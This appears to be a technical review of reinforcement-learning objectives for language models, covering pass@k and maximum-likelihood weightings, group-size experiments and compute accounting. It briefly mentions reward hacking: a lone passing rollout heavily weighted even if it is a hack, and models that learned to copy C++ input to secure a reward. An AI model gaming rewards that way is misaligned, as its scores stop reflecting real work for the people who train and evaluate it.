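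Conversely, a suitable f can produce any polynomial of that degree. With one rollout, the weight has to be constant, so the only possible objective is the average pass rate. With two, the weight can be any linear function of p. No finite group can produce the weight 1/p, because 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero and a polynomial stays finite. When successes are very rare, only the m = 0 term matters and the weight is G·f(1), so it depends entirely on how the rule treats a group's only pass.

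### Maximum likelihood as a series in pass@k

The weight 1/p comes from *maximum likelihood*, the usual objective for training image classifiers, which maximises the average logarithm of the probability of the right answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) applies this objective to pass-or-fail rewards in a method called MaxRL. The weight appears because ∇log p = ∇p/p. Under the logarithm, raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising one from 0.5 to 1.

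The derivation starts from the series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent rollouts all fail. One minus this is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k rollouts passes. Taking gradients therefore gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k, \qquad \nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

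The k = 1 term alone is the gradient of the ordinary pass rate. Later terms add weight mostly to hard prompts, because (1 − p)^(k−1) shrinks quickly when p is large. Stopping at k = G leaves a geometric series:

$$w(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{G}(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}.$$

This polynomial has degree G − 1, so a group of G rollouts is just large enough to produce it. The rule that does so averages the log-probability gradients over the passing rollouts only, so f(K) = 1/K, and makes no update if every rollout fails. The log-probability gradient of a passing rollout is ∇p/p on average, and the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^G. Their product is ∇p times the weight above.

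Plain REINFORCE sums the same gradients from passing rollouts but divides by G instead of K. More rollouts improve its estimate of a fixed objective, whereas in MaxRL they also bring the objective itself closer to the average of log p.

To reduce noise, Tajwar and colleagues subtract the average log-probability gradient of the whole group, a control variate with mean zero. They leave all-fail groups out of the update entirely, because this worked better in practice. The advantage becomes

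$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{mean}(r)}.$$

For a group of eight with two passes, MaxRL's advantage is +3 for each pass and −1 for each fail, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Leaving out the control variate when every rollout fails slightly changes the objective, because the control variate's mean over the remaining groups is not zero. This removes exactly the last term of the series, so the practical version targets order G − 1, with the weight [1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)]/p. In groups of two this weight is 1, and the advantages are identical to GRPO's. The methods first differ in groups of three, where GRPO's weight is constant and MaxRL's is 2 − p.

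The table compares the weights at the two extremes of difficulty.

| Rule | Weight for very rare successes | G = 8 | G = 64 | Weight for very easy prompts, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | (G − 1)/G, about 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GRPO | √(G − 1) | 2.65 | 7.94 | 7.94 |
| MaxRL, passes only | G | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| MaxRL, practical version | G − 1 | 7 | 63 | 1 |

The figures for rare successes apply when p is well below 1/G. When p is well above 1/G, MaxRL's weight is close to the maximum-likelihood weight, 1/p. When p is near 1/G, the gap is larger. With 64 terms and p = 0.01, MaxRL's weight is 47, about half the maximum-likelihood weight of 100.

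GRPO gives very easy prompts as much weight as very hard ones, while MaxRL gives very easy prompts the least weight. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts helps narrow the range of solutions a model produces, but they don't test this. MaxRL also gives a single rare pass a lot of influence. If only one sample in a group of 64 passes, its advantage is 63, whether the answer is correct or a reward hack.

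### What happened in MaxRL's experiments

For image classification, the maximum-likelihood gradient can be computed exactly, which allows a direct comparison. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 when a sampled class matched the label. MaxRL came closer to maximum-likelihood training as the number of rollouts grew, and roughly matched it at 1,024 or more rollouts per image. GRPO also improved with more rollouts but stayed behind, and REINFORCE with a baseline barely learned.

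REINFORCE may have failed mostly because its steps were too short, which makes its failure weaker evidence than it looks. The untrained network has a pass rate of about 0.001 on every image, so at first REINFORCE and MaxRL weight the images almost equally and differ mainly in step size. With 1,024 rollouts, MaxRL's expected step is about 640 times as long as REINFORCE's. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which, unlike Adam, does not cancel such a factor, and the highest learning rate tried was only ten times the one used.

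The next test used a three-million-parameter transformer and a million generated mazes, to approximate an unlimited supply of training data. Each run lasted 9,000 steps with 256 mazes per step, so the model saw each maze only about 2.3 times on average. The number of rollouts per maze ranged from 4 to 128. MaxRL with 4 rollouts beat RLOO with 128 at every pass@k measured, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

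RLOO has the same objective at every group size. Its runs with 128 rollouts had less noise and 32 times as much data as MaxRL's runs with 4, so noise and data volume cannot explain why RLOO did worse. The weighting alone may not explain the gap either, since with four rollouts MaxRL gives the hardest prompts at most three times the weight of the easiest. All methods used the same learning rate, so some of the gap may again come from step size.

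A 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model was trained for 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL started more slowly, overtook them at about 30 and kept improving. The table gives final results, in percentages, for groups of 128, together with a lower-compute maze comparison that used 32 mazes per step.

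| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| Training on pass@16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, the methods were within six points of each other with one answer per problem but 35 points apart with 1,024. MaxRL helped there mainly by keeping the model able to solve a wider range of problems. During training, RLOO and GRPO pushed most problems to a pass rate of nearly 0 or nearly 1, while MaxRL kept many in between.

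Tajwar and colleagues also varied the group size for MaxRL alone on GSM8K. Performance rose steadily from 1 rollout to 128, and the gain was largest at high k, reaching almost 30 per cent at pass@2048. Every run used the same number of prompts and steps, so larger groups also meant more data and less noise. In separate measurements, the noise in MaxRL's gradient fell relative to the gradient's length as groups grew, even though the weight on rare successes rose. The improvement could therefore come from the change in objective, the lower noise or the additional rollouts.

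The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per step. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also had better pass@k than the untrained model, whereas GRPO often did worse than the untrained model at high k. MaxRL matched GRPO's pass@k with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples, assuming a perfect verifier to pick out the correct one. Given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the four-billion-parameter model solved 27 after MaxRL, compared with 23 both after GRPO and before training.

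Two other weightings help show whether MaxRL's advantage comes from favouring hard prompts. The weight p(1 − p), which favours medium prompts, ended about 30 per cent behind MaxRL at pass@2048 on GSM8K. A weight proportional to 1/√p, between RLOO's weight and maximum likelihood's 1/p, ended about 20 per cent behind. In these runs, giving more weight to hard prompts kept more problems solvable, up to 1/p, the steepest weighting tested.

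### Whether closer to maximum likelihood is better

Zheng's *RL2ML* extends the 1/p weighting to a family of objectives whose weights approach p^(−γ) in large groups. γ = 0 gives the average pass rate, γ = 1 gives MaxRL, and larger values give hard prompts even more weight. Each objective has an exact estimator for a finite group, which multiplies the average gradient of the passing rollouts by a factor that depends on K. When one rollout in a group of eight passes, the factor is 0.125 at γ = 0, 0.39 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 4.5 at γ = 2. When all eight pass, it is 1 at every γ.

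Training ends after a finite number of steps, so Zheng compares objectives by how much they improve the evaluation metric in a step of fixed length. Extra weight on a hard prompt leaves less of the step for the others. If the hard prompt's pass rate barely responds to changes in the weights, or if raising it adds little to the metric, the extra weight does little good. A high γ also adds noise, because the largest multipliers apply to groups with the fewest passes, where the average gradient depends on one or two rollouts. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the metric, the prompts and the noise, and may be below 1.

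These conclusions rest on derivations and stylised curves, not training runs. Zheng's criterion is also limited to one step ahead and assumes that prompts do not affect one another. Under those assumptions, the best weight is proportional to the metric's derivative. For pass@1, or single-answer accuracy, that derivative is a constant, so the criterion favours plain pass-rate training. On GSM8K, plain pass-rate training led at first, but MaxRL overtook it at pass@1 after about 30 passes through the data. A one-step criterion cannot account for gains that appear so late, though it may be a better guide for short runs.

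### Graded rewards

MaxRL needs a pass-or-fail reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 by treating every possible threshold τ as a separate pass mark. The average reward equals the probability of exceeding τ, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average logarithm of that probability instead:

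$$J = \int_0^1 \log \Pr(r > \tau)\,d\tau.$$

Each threshold τ has MaxRL's weight, with p replaced by the probability of exceeding τ, so rewards that the model seldom reaches count for more. The series also has the same form, with pass@k replaced by the expected best reward among k rollouts. A group of G rollouts again truncates it at order G, or G − 1 after centring.

To compute the update, the software divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that score above it. If four rollouts score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, all four share the credit for thresholds below 0.1, three share it from 0.1 to 0.4, two share it from 0.4 to 0.7, and the best gets all of it from 0.7 to 1.0. Their total credits are 0.025, 0.125, 0.275 and 0.575. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −0.225, −0.125, +0.025 and +0.325. The second-best rollout's advantage is one thirteenth of the best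 rollout's, compared with one third under GRPO.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues first trained a network to draw a box around the object in a photograph, a task for which they could calculate the exact objective. As the group size rose from 16 to 1,024 rollouts, TailRL's gradient aligned more closely with the exact gradient, and its results approached those of training on the exact objective. Even with 16 rollouts, TailRL beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

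A maze test used groups of 16 and starting models whose success rate at finding a shortest path ranged from about 1 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest starting models, while TailRL still improved. The three methods performed similarly when the starting model found shortest paths more often.

The methods differed most clearly when models were trained to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. An incorrect program received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speed-up over the original, so copying the input was a safe way to get a reward of 1. Before training, 2.1 per cent of the rollouts from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were both correct and faster. With 16 rollouts per program, the models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. Over 98 per cent of their answers were correct, but their average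 reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92. On test programs, its best answer out of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the best answers from the GRPO and RLOO models were no faster than the original.

TailRL, which favours rare high rewards, achieved a higher average reward than RLOO, even though RLOO maximises the average directly. RLOO was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to a reliable copying strategy mostly produced broken programs.

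### Training on pass@k directly

An engineer can also pick one value of k and train on pass@k alone. The weight is then k(1 − p)^(k−1), a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a group needs at least k rollouts. Increasing the group size G beyond k only reduces noise in the estimate, whereas in MaxRL it also changes the objective.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives an unbiased gradient for any k up to the group size G by averaging over every subset of k rollouts. In the version used for training, a passing rollout gets credit for each subset in which it is the only pass, because that subset would have failed without it. With k = 4 and eight rollouts, a lone pass gets 0.50, two passes get 0.29 each and five get 0.01 each. With six or more passes, no rollout gets credit. When k equals G, only groups with exactly one pass give a signal, which helps explain why the estimate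 gets noisier as k approaches G.

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models were trained with 16 rollouts per prompt. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, in per cent. The last column shows results for an earlier method that requires k = G.

| Model and task | Trained on pass@1 | Trained on pass@8 | Trained on pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 19.5 / 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 48.2 / 58.6 |
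| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 34.4 / 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 | 62.8 / 75.5 |

Training on pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. It raised pass@16 more than training on pass@16 itself did, which Walder and Karkhanis attribute to noise. They avoided the loss in pass@1 by training on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to pass@1. On an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which were very hard for these models, pass@1 reached 27 to 30 per cent with training on pass@8 but stalled at 2 to 3 per cent with training on pass@1.

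Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, report higher pass@k with no loss in pass@1. Their simplest version splits a prompt's rollouts into separate sets of k, scores each set by its best answer, and gives every member the set's advantage. Drawing overlapping sets at random from 32 rollouts worked better than splitting the same 32, and nearly as well as splitting 128. A third version calculates the average over all possible sets. They also divide by the standard deviation of the set scores, so their objective is not exactly pass@k. By the argument in the previous section, the objective in very large groups is the arcsine transformation of pass@k, which favours hard prompts less steeply than the logarithm does when pass@k is near zero.

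For a single prompt, pass@k rises whenever p rises, so pass@1 and pass@k can conflict only when raising p on one prompt lowers it on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this case by comparing the pass-rate gradients of different prompts, which can point in opposing directions. Training on pass@k gives more weight to hard prompts, and if their gradients oppose those of the other prompts, average pass@1 can fall while pass@k rises. Whether pass@1 falls therefore depends on the model and the training set, which may be why the two groups of researchers got different results.

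Training with a single k also gives very little weight to prompts of medium difficulty. With k = 16, the weight is 16 for a prompt the model almost never solves, 0.56 at a pass rate of 0.2 and 0.0005 at 0.5. MaxRL's weight never falls below 1. Tajwar and colleagues compared the two methods using groups of 128, and MaxRL scored higher than pass@16 training even on pass@16, with 60.3 per cent against 53.6 on GSM8K and 92.2 against 76.7 on mazes. They suggest that combining many values of k makes better use of the same rollouts, but they did not test that explanation separately.

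## Measured effects of group size when compute is held equal

A larger group means more rollouts per prompt, so which group size performs better can depend on whether a sweep holds steps, prompts or total rollouts fixed.

### Equal steps, unequal rollouts

Many reports of a benefit from larger groups compare runs after the same number of steps. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) gives GRPO's peak accuracy for four models, both with 2,048 rollouts per step and with four or eight times as many. The larger runs used 128 prompts per step, with groups of 128 for the smallest model and 64 for the others. If the smaller runs used the same number of prompts, their groups had 16 rollouts each. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven mathematics benchmarks.

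| Model size | 2,048 rollouts per step | More rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 43.1% | 45.9% (16,384 rollouts) |
| 4B | 47.0% | 49.5% (8,192) |
| 8B | 49.3% | 49.4% (8,192) |
| 14B | 56.0% | 59.6% (8,192) |

The extra rollouts improved results by up to 3.6 points, but by almost nothing for the 8B model. The comparison does not show whether runs with smaller groups would have caught up if they had trained four or eight times as long.

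Smaller sweeps have the same limitation. *GD²PO* (2026), which trains a model to be both helpful and safe, reports better results at step 100 with groups of eight than with groups of four. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, cutting the group size from five to three under the same schedule lowered the score by 0.9 points. The paper attributes the drop to tied groups. This is plausible, since at a pass rate of 0.5, a quarter of groups of three tie, compared with 6 per cent of groups of five. But the run with smaller groups also generated 40 per cent fewer rollouts. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found steadier training and higher accuracy with larger groups on Countdown, a number puzzle.

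In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), doubling the group size from 8 to 16 raised the success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 95.0 to 97.7 per cent. A rival method reached 92.9 per cent with groups of 16, so the choice of method mattered more than the doubling.

### The same runs under two accountings

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 samples per prompt. Groups of 32 had the lowest error rate on held-out problems when the models had seen the same number of distinct training problems. When compute was held equal instead, small groups did better at low compute budgets and large groups did better at high ones.

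Both plots show the same runs, one against the number of problems and the other against computation. After a given number of problems, a run with groups of 32 has generated eight times as many rollouts as a run with groups of 4. The plot against computation counts these extra rollouts, so the run with groups of 32 starts behind and has to overtake the other. The plot against problems is more useful to a team that is short of good problems, and the plot against computation is more useful to a team that is short of computing power.

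Tan and colleagues list the same learning rate for all their experiments. Updates from large groups are less noisy, and if that would have allowed a higher rate, large groups might have overtaken small ones at a lower compute budget.

### The IsoCompute Playbook

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, designed a whole study around equal numbers of rollouts and spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on it. They write the total number of rollouts as

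$$C = B \times G \times M,$$

where B is the number of prompts per step, G the number of rollouts per prompt and M the number of steps. For each total C, they looked for the split that gives the best results on validation problems.

Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either an easy or a hard set of mathematics problems. In sixteen attempts per problem before training, the model solved each of the 6,000 easy problems 30 to 60 per cent of the time and each of the 5,000 hard problems at most once. The sweep covered 32 to 1,024 prompts per step and groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt, with at most 65,536 rollouts per step on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set.

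The learning rate scaled with the square root of the number of rollouts per step. In a test with 8,192 rollouts, this rule worked better than a constant rate or one proportional to the number of rollouts. The easy runs also had a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, because the model's answers otherwise lost variety too early. The hard runs had neither, because both made training unstable.

### How the best group size grows with compute

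With B fixed at 32, larger groups allow fewer steps for the same number of rollouts. One million rollouts are enough for about 3,900 steps with groups of 8, but only 61 with groups of 512.

For each group size, Cheng and colleagues plotted validation accuracy against total rollouts and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points where accuracy reached a new high. The best group size at a given budget is the one whose curve is highest there. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while large groups started more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best group size grew with the budget. (The group size that minimises the gradient error of a single step, by contrast, does not depend on the budget.) Plotted against the budget on logarithmic axes, the best group size also follows an S-curve, which flattens at 512 rollouts per prompt on the easy set and at a smaller number on the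 hard set.

Cheng and colleagues explain that the plateau is lower on the hard set because very large groups use most of their rollouts on problems that the model still fails to solve. Rare successes need many attempts, but smaller groups allow more updates, which improve the model on problems it can sometimes solve.

When B is held at 32, larger groups also mean more rollouts in each update, so this comparison changes both at once. A second comparison fixes the number of rollouts per step, so larger groups mean fewer prompts. With 8,192 rollouts per step on the easy set, small groups did best in short runs and larger groups did best in long runs. This is better evidence that group size itself matters, but on the hard set the best group size rose and fell irregularly as runs got longer.

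The number of prompts had less effect than group size. On the easy set, validation accuracy varied by 9.2 per cent across group sizes and by 1.9 per cent across numbers of prompts. On the hard set the ranges were 3.1 and 2.2 per cent, too close to conclude that group size was the dominant factor. When group size, number of prompts and number of steps could all vary, the best group size again grew with the budget. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size from the fitted curve, using the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable, and spending the rest of the budget on steps.

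### Reliability on easy problems, coverage on hard ones

Larger groups helped in different ways on the easy and hard sets, which the average score does not show. *Best@4* is the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct, which is the same as pass@4. *Worst@4* is the share for which all four are correct. On easy problems, the group size that maximized worst@4 was larger than the one that maximized best@4, so large groups mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard problems, best@4 peaked at the larger group size, so large groups mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all.

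Part of this split comes from the measures themselves. For a problem with pass rate p, the expected values are

$$\text{best@}4 = 1-(1-p)^4, \qquad \text{worst@}4 = p^4.$$

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases worst@4 from 0.06 to 0.41, but best@4 only from 0.94 to nearly 1, so worst@4 has much more room to improve on easy problems. Raising p from 0 to 0.2 increases best@4 to 0.59, but worst@4 only to 0.002.

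The distribution of pass rates also changed with group size. Cheng and colleagues compared groups of 8 and 128 after the same number of rollouts. On the easy set, groups of 8 pushed many problems towards a pass rate of 1 but left others near 0, even though the model had solved each of these problems at least 30 per cent of the time before training. Progress was more even with groups of 128. On the hard set, groups of 128 left fewer problems with a pass rate of 0, while groups of 8 made the model more reliable on a smaller number of problems.

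### Why larger groups might help

A simple theory predicts that small groups should win. For a single problem, and a policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, Cheng and colleagues extend a known convergence result to groups of G. After t steps, the gap to perfect performance is at most of order

$$\frac{a}{G\,t} + \frac{b}{t},$$

where a reflects the noise in the gradient and b does not. With a fixed number of rollouts G × t, the first term is constant and the second shrinks as t grows. The best choice is therefore the smallest group and the most steps.

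They attribute the opposite result in their experiments to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. They argue that larger groups spread each step's progress more evenly over the problems. The pass-rate distributions fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because they didn't directly vary the amount of interference in any run.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether large groups help by giving a more accurate baseline. One run computed advantages from 256 rollouts per prompt but updated the model on a random 64 of them. It did about as well as an ordinary run with 64 rollouts, as expected, because the baseline error at that size adds less than 2 per cent to the rollout noise. Both did worse than a run that used all 256 in the update. They conclude that the benefit of large groups comes mostly from broader exploration. But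 the full run also averaged its gradient over four times as many rollouts, and the test cannot separate the effect of this averaging from that of exploration.

The objective may be another cause. These runs divide by the group's standard deviation, so larger groups also give more weight to prompts with extreme pass rates. PPO runs, which take their baseline from a separate network, suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In those runs, larger groups again did better on the hard set at equal compute, though the large sizes differed little on the easy set.

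Groups larger than 8 also performed best at high compute budgets for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the best size varied with the model and the data. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best size levelled off at 256, and training with groups of 512 led to overfitting. A curve fitted in one project therefore indicates the direction of the trend in another, but not the best group size.

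### Two rollouts against sixteen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO needs only two rollouts per prompt. They start from the fact that a GRPO update moves the model towards the average passing answer and away from the average failing one. This resembles direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer. A group of two with one pass and one fail works like a DPO pair, except that DPO shrinks the update for a pair as the model learns to rank it correctly.

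On this view, group size affects only how precisely the model estimates the contrast between passes and fails, and sampling more prompts can make up for smaller groups. But GRPO weights prompts differently with groups of 2 than with groups of 16, so comparing the two sizes also means comparing two objectives. Wu and colleagues call the weighting a design choice and leave open whether it helps.

The main experiment used 7,500 mathematics problems and made ten passes through them. Each update used 512 rollouts, either 16 for each of 32 prompts or 2 for each of 256 prompts. The table gives single-answer accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

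| Model and training set | Before training | G = 2 | G = 16 | Hours, G = 2 | Hours, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO subset | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

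Wu and colleagues report that groups of two reached 98.1 per cent of the performance of groups of sixteen, using 12.5 per cent of the rollouts and 21 per cent of the training time. By the averages in the table, groups of two achieved 94 per cent of the improvement that groups of sixteen made over the untrained models.

This is a large saving, but the experiment does not show that using pairs caused it. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so the runs with pairs generated 0.15 million rollouts and the runs with groups of sixteen generated 1.2 million. The runs with pairs also took about 290 steps instead of 2,300, with eight times the learning rate to compensate. The experiment did not include a run with groups of sixteen that used the higher learning rate and stopped after 0.15 million rollouts. If such a run scored nearly as well as the full run, the saving would come from stopping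 early and taking larger steps, not from the group size.

Their argument about hard problems has a similar gap. They prove that eight visits to a problem with two rollouts each are at least as likely to produce a pass as one visit with sixteen, provided the pass rate does not fall during training. The proof assumes the same total number of rollouts per problem, but in the experiment each problem had 20 rollouts in one run and 160 in the other. With a constant pass rate of 0.05, the chance of at least one pass is 64 per cent with 20 rollouts and over 99.9 per cent with 160.

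In a longer experiment on MATH, Wu and colleagues compared training on pairs of samples with training on groups of sixteen, measured by elapsed time. When both samples in a pair earned the same reward, they replaced the pair with new samples, as DAPO does. Training on pairs reached higher accuracy and took less time.

### One rollout per prompt

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, start from an even simpler method that uses 32 prompts per step, one rollout per prompt, and the raw reward in place of an advantage. They treat this as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which a learner sees a situation, chooses one action and immediately receives a reward. They tested the method on three models with between half a billion and about one billion parameters. It raised test accuracy on GSM8K by 0.44 to 0.60, from near zero, and on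 MATH by 0 to 0.18.

The next experiment varied the number of prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt. The table gives test accuracy, and its column labels show prompts times rollouts per prompt. In the first column, seven additional rollouts per prompt contributed to the advantage calculation but not to the update.

| Model and data | 32 × 1 | 32 × 8 | 32 × 64 | 256 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
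| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The steps and prompts are fixed across the first three columns. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt took eight times the sampling and changed accuracy by between −0.01 and +0.09. The runs in the second and fourth columns both used 256 rollouts per step, and groups of eight did better in all six cases. Xie and colleagues tried splits of 256 rollouts ranging from one prompt with 256 rollouts to 256 prompts with one rollout each, and 32 prompts with eight rollouts each was the best or close to it.

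Small gaps in this table are weak evidence. Qwen scored 0.40 on GSM8K with 256 prompts and one rollout each, but 0.45 with the simplest method and only 32 prompts. All batch sizes used the same learning rate, which may have lowered the scores of the larger batches.

Xie and colleagues also computed baselines from a mixture of new rollouts and stored ones from earlier steps. They report that one new and seven stored rollouts per prompt did as well as eight new ones, which would mean that a good baseline matters more than the number of rollouts in the update. But this does not fit their earlier test, in which updating on one rollout, with seven other new ones used only for the baseline, reached only 0.48 for Qwen on GSM8K, compared with 0.56 for the full group. Stored rollouts come from older versions of the model and should not make a better baseline than new ones, so the result needs replication.

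### Small groups in classical control

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested GRPO on standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated humanoid walk. They tried groups of 8 to 128 attempts, called episodes, with a budget of one million simulation steps and ten runs per setting. Groups of 8 generally did best.

A fixed budget of simulation steps favours small groups because it allows them more updates. If every pole-balancing episode lasts the full 500 steps, the budget allows 250 updates with groups of 8 but only about 15 with groups of 128. However, the extra updates cannot be the whole explanation, because small groups largely kept their advantage when de Oliveira and colleagues compared results after the same number of updates.

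They suspect the cause is how they formed groups. In a language model's group, all the answers respond to one prompt, but these groups combined episodes from separate simulations with different starting states. An episode could score above average because it started in a good position rather than because the policy acted well. This is a good reason not to apply the result to language models, but it does not explain why groups of 8 did better than larger ones, since eight randomly chosen episodes are no more alike on average than 128.

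### Which results conflict

*It Takes Two* (Wu and colleagues) and the *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng and colleagues) can be reconciled at low compute budgets but conflict on longer training. Wu and colleagues' main runs stopped after at most 1.2 million rollouts, and Cheng and colleagues report that small groups can be the better choice at low budgets, though they tested no groups smaller than 8. With longer training, small groups levelled off in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but groups of two stayed ahead of groups of sixteen in Wu and colleagues' longer run on MATH.

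The learning rate could account for some of this. Cheng and colleagues set it by the number of rollouts per step, so 256 prompts with two rollouts each and 32 prompts with sixteen would have the same rate. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues set it by the number of prompts, which gave pairs eight times the rate of groups of sixteen. Replacing tied pairs may also have helped, since half of pairs tie even at a pass rate of 0.5. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for pairs and for groups of sixteen, treat ties the same way in both, count discarded rollouts, and run for several million rollouts.

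Xie and colleagues found that 256 prompts with one rollout each did worse than 32 prompts with eight, while Wu and colleagues found that 256 prompts with two rollouts each nearly matched 32 prompts with 16. Two differences between the experiments may explain this apparent conflict. A single rollout can't be compared with others from the same prompt to provide a baseline, so going from one rollout to two changes more than the sample count. Wu and colleagues also raised the learning rate for the larger number of prompts, while Xie and colleagues kept it fixed.

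## Very large groups and where the gains stop

Long training runs eventually stall. ProRL, an Nvidia recipe that samples 16 rollouts per prompt, stops producing clear gains after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the remedy is to sample hundreds of rollouts per prompt rather than train for more steps.

### How one update moves probability

Their theory treats an answer as a single token from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own adjustable score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because probabilities add up to one, raising one token takes probability from the others. Training draws G tokens and gives each correct one the reward R_c and each wrong one the reward R_w, which is zero or negative. Tokens outside the sample have a reward of zero. One gradient step then changes Q, the total probability of all correct tokens,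 by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{G}\Big[(R_c - S)(1-Q)A_2 + (S - R_w)\,Q\,B_2 + S\,\big(Q\,U_- - (1-Q)\,U_+\big)\Big].$$

Here η is the learning rate, and S is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens. The other symbols are sums of squared probabilities: A₂ over sampled correct tokens, B₂ over sampled wrong ones, U₊ over unsampled correct ones, and U₋ over unsampled wrong ones.

The first term comes from raising the sampled correct tokens and the second from lowering the sampled wrong ones, and neither can be negative. The third comes from the unsampled tokens. If S is positive, the step lowers the logits of all unsampled tokens, with the largest drops for the most probable ones. This helps if those probable tokens are wrong and hurts if they are correct.

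Suppose a correct token X has probability 0.1, another correct token Y has 0.5, and thousands of wrong tokens share the remaining 0.4. Let R_c be 1. If the group contains only X, then S is 0.1. The first term is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.01 = +0.0036, and the third is about −0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.0100. The third term outweighs the first, so the update makes a correct answer less likely overall, even though the model drew one. If the group contains both X and Y, the third term is close to zero and the first is +0.0416.

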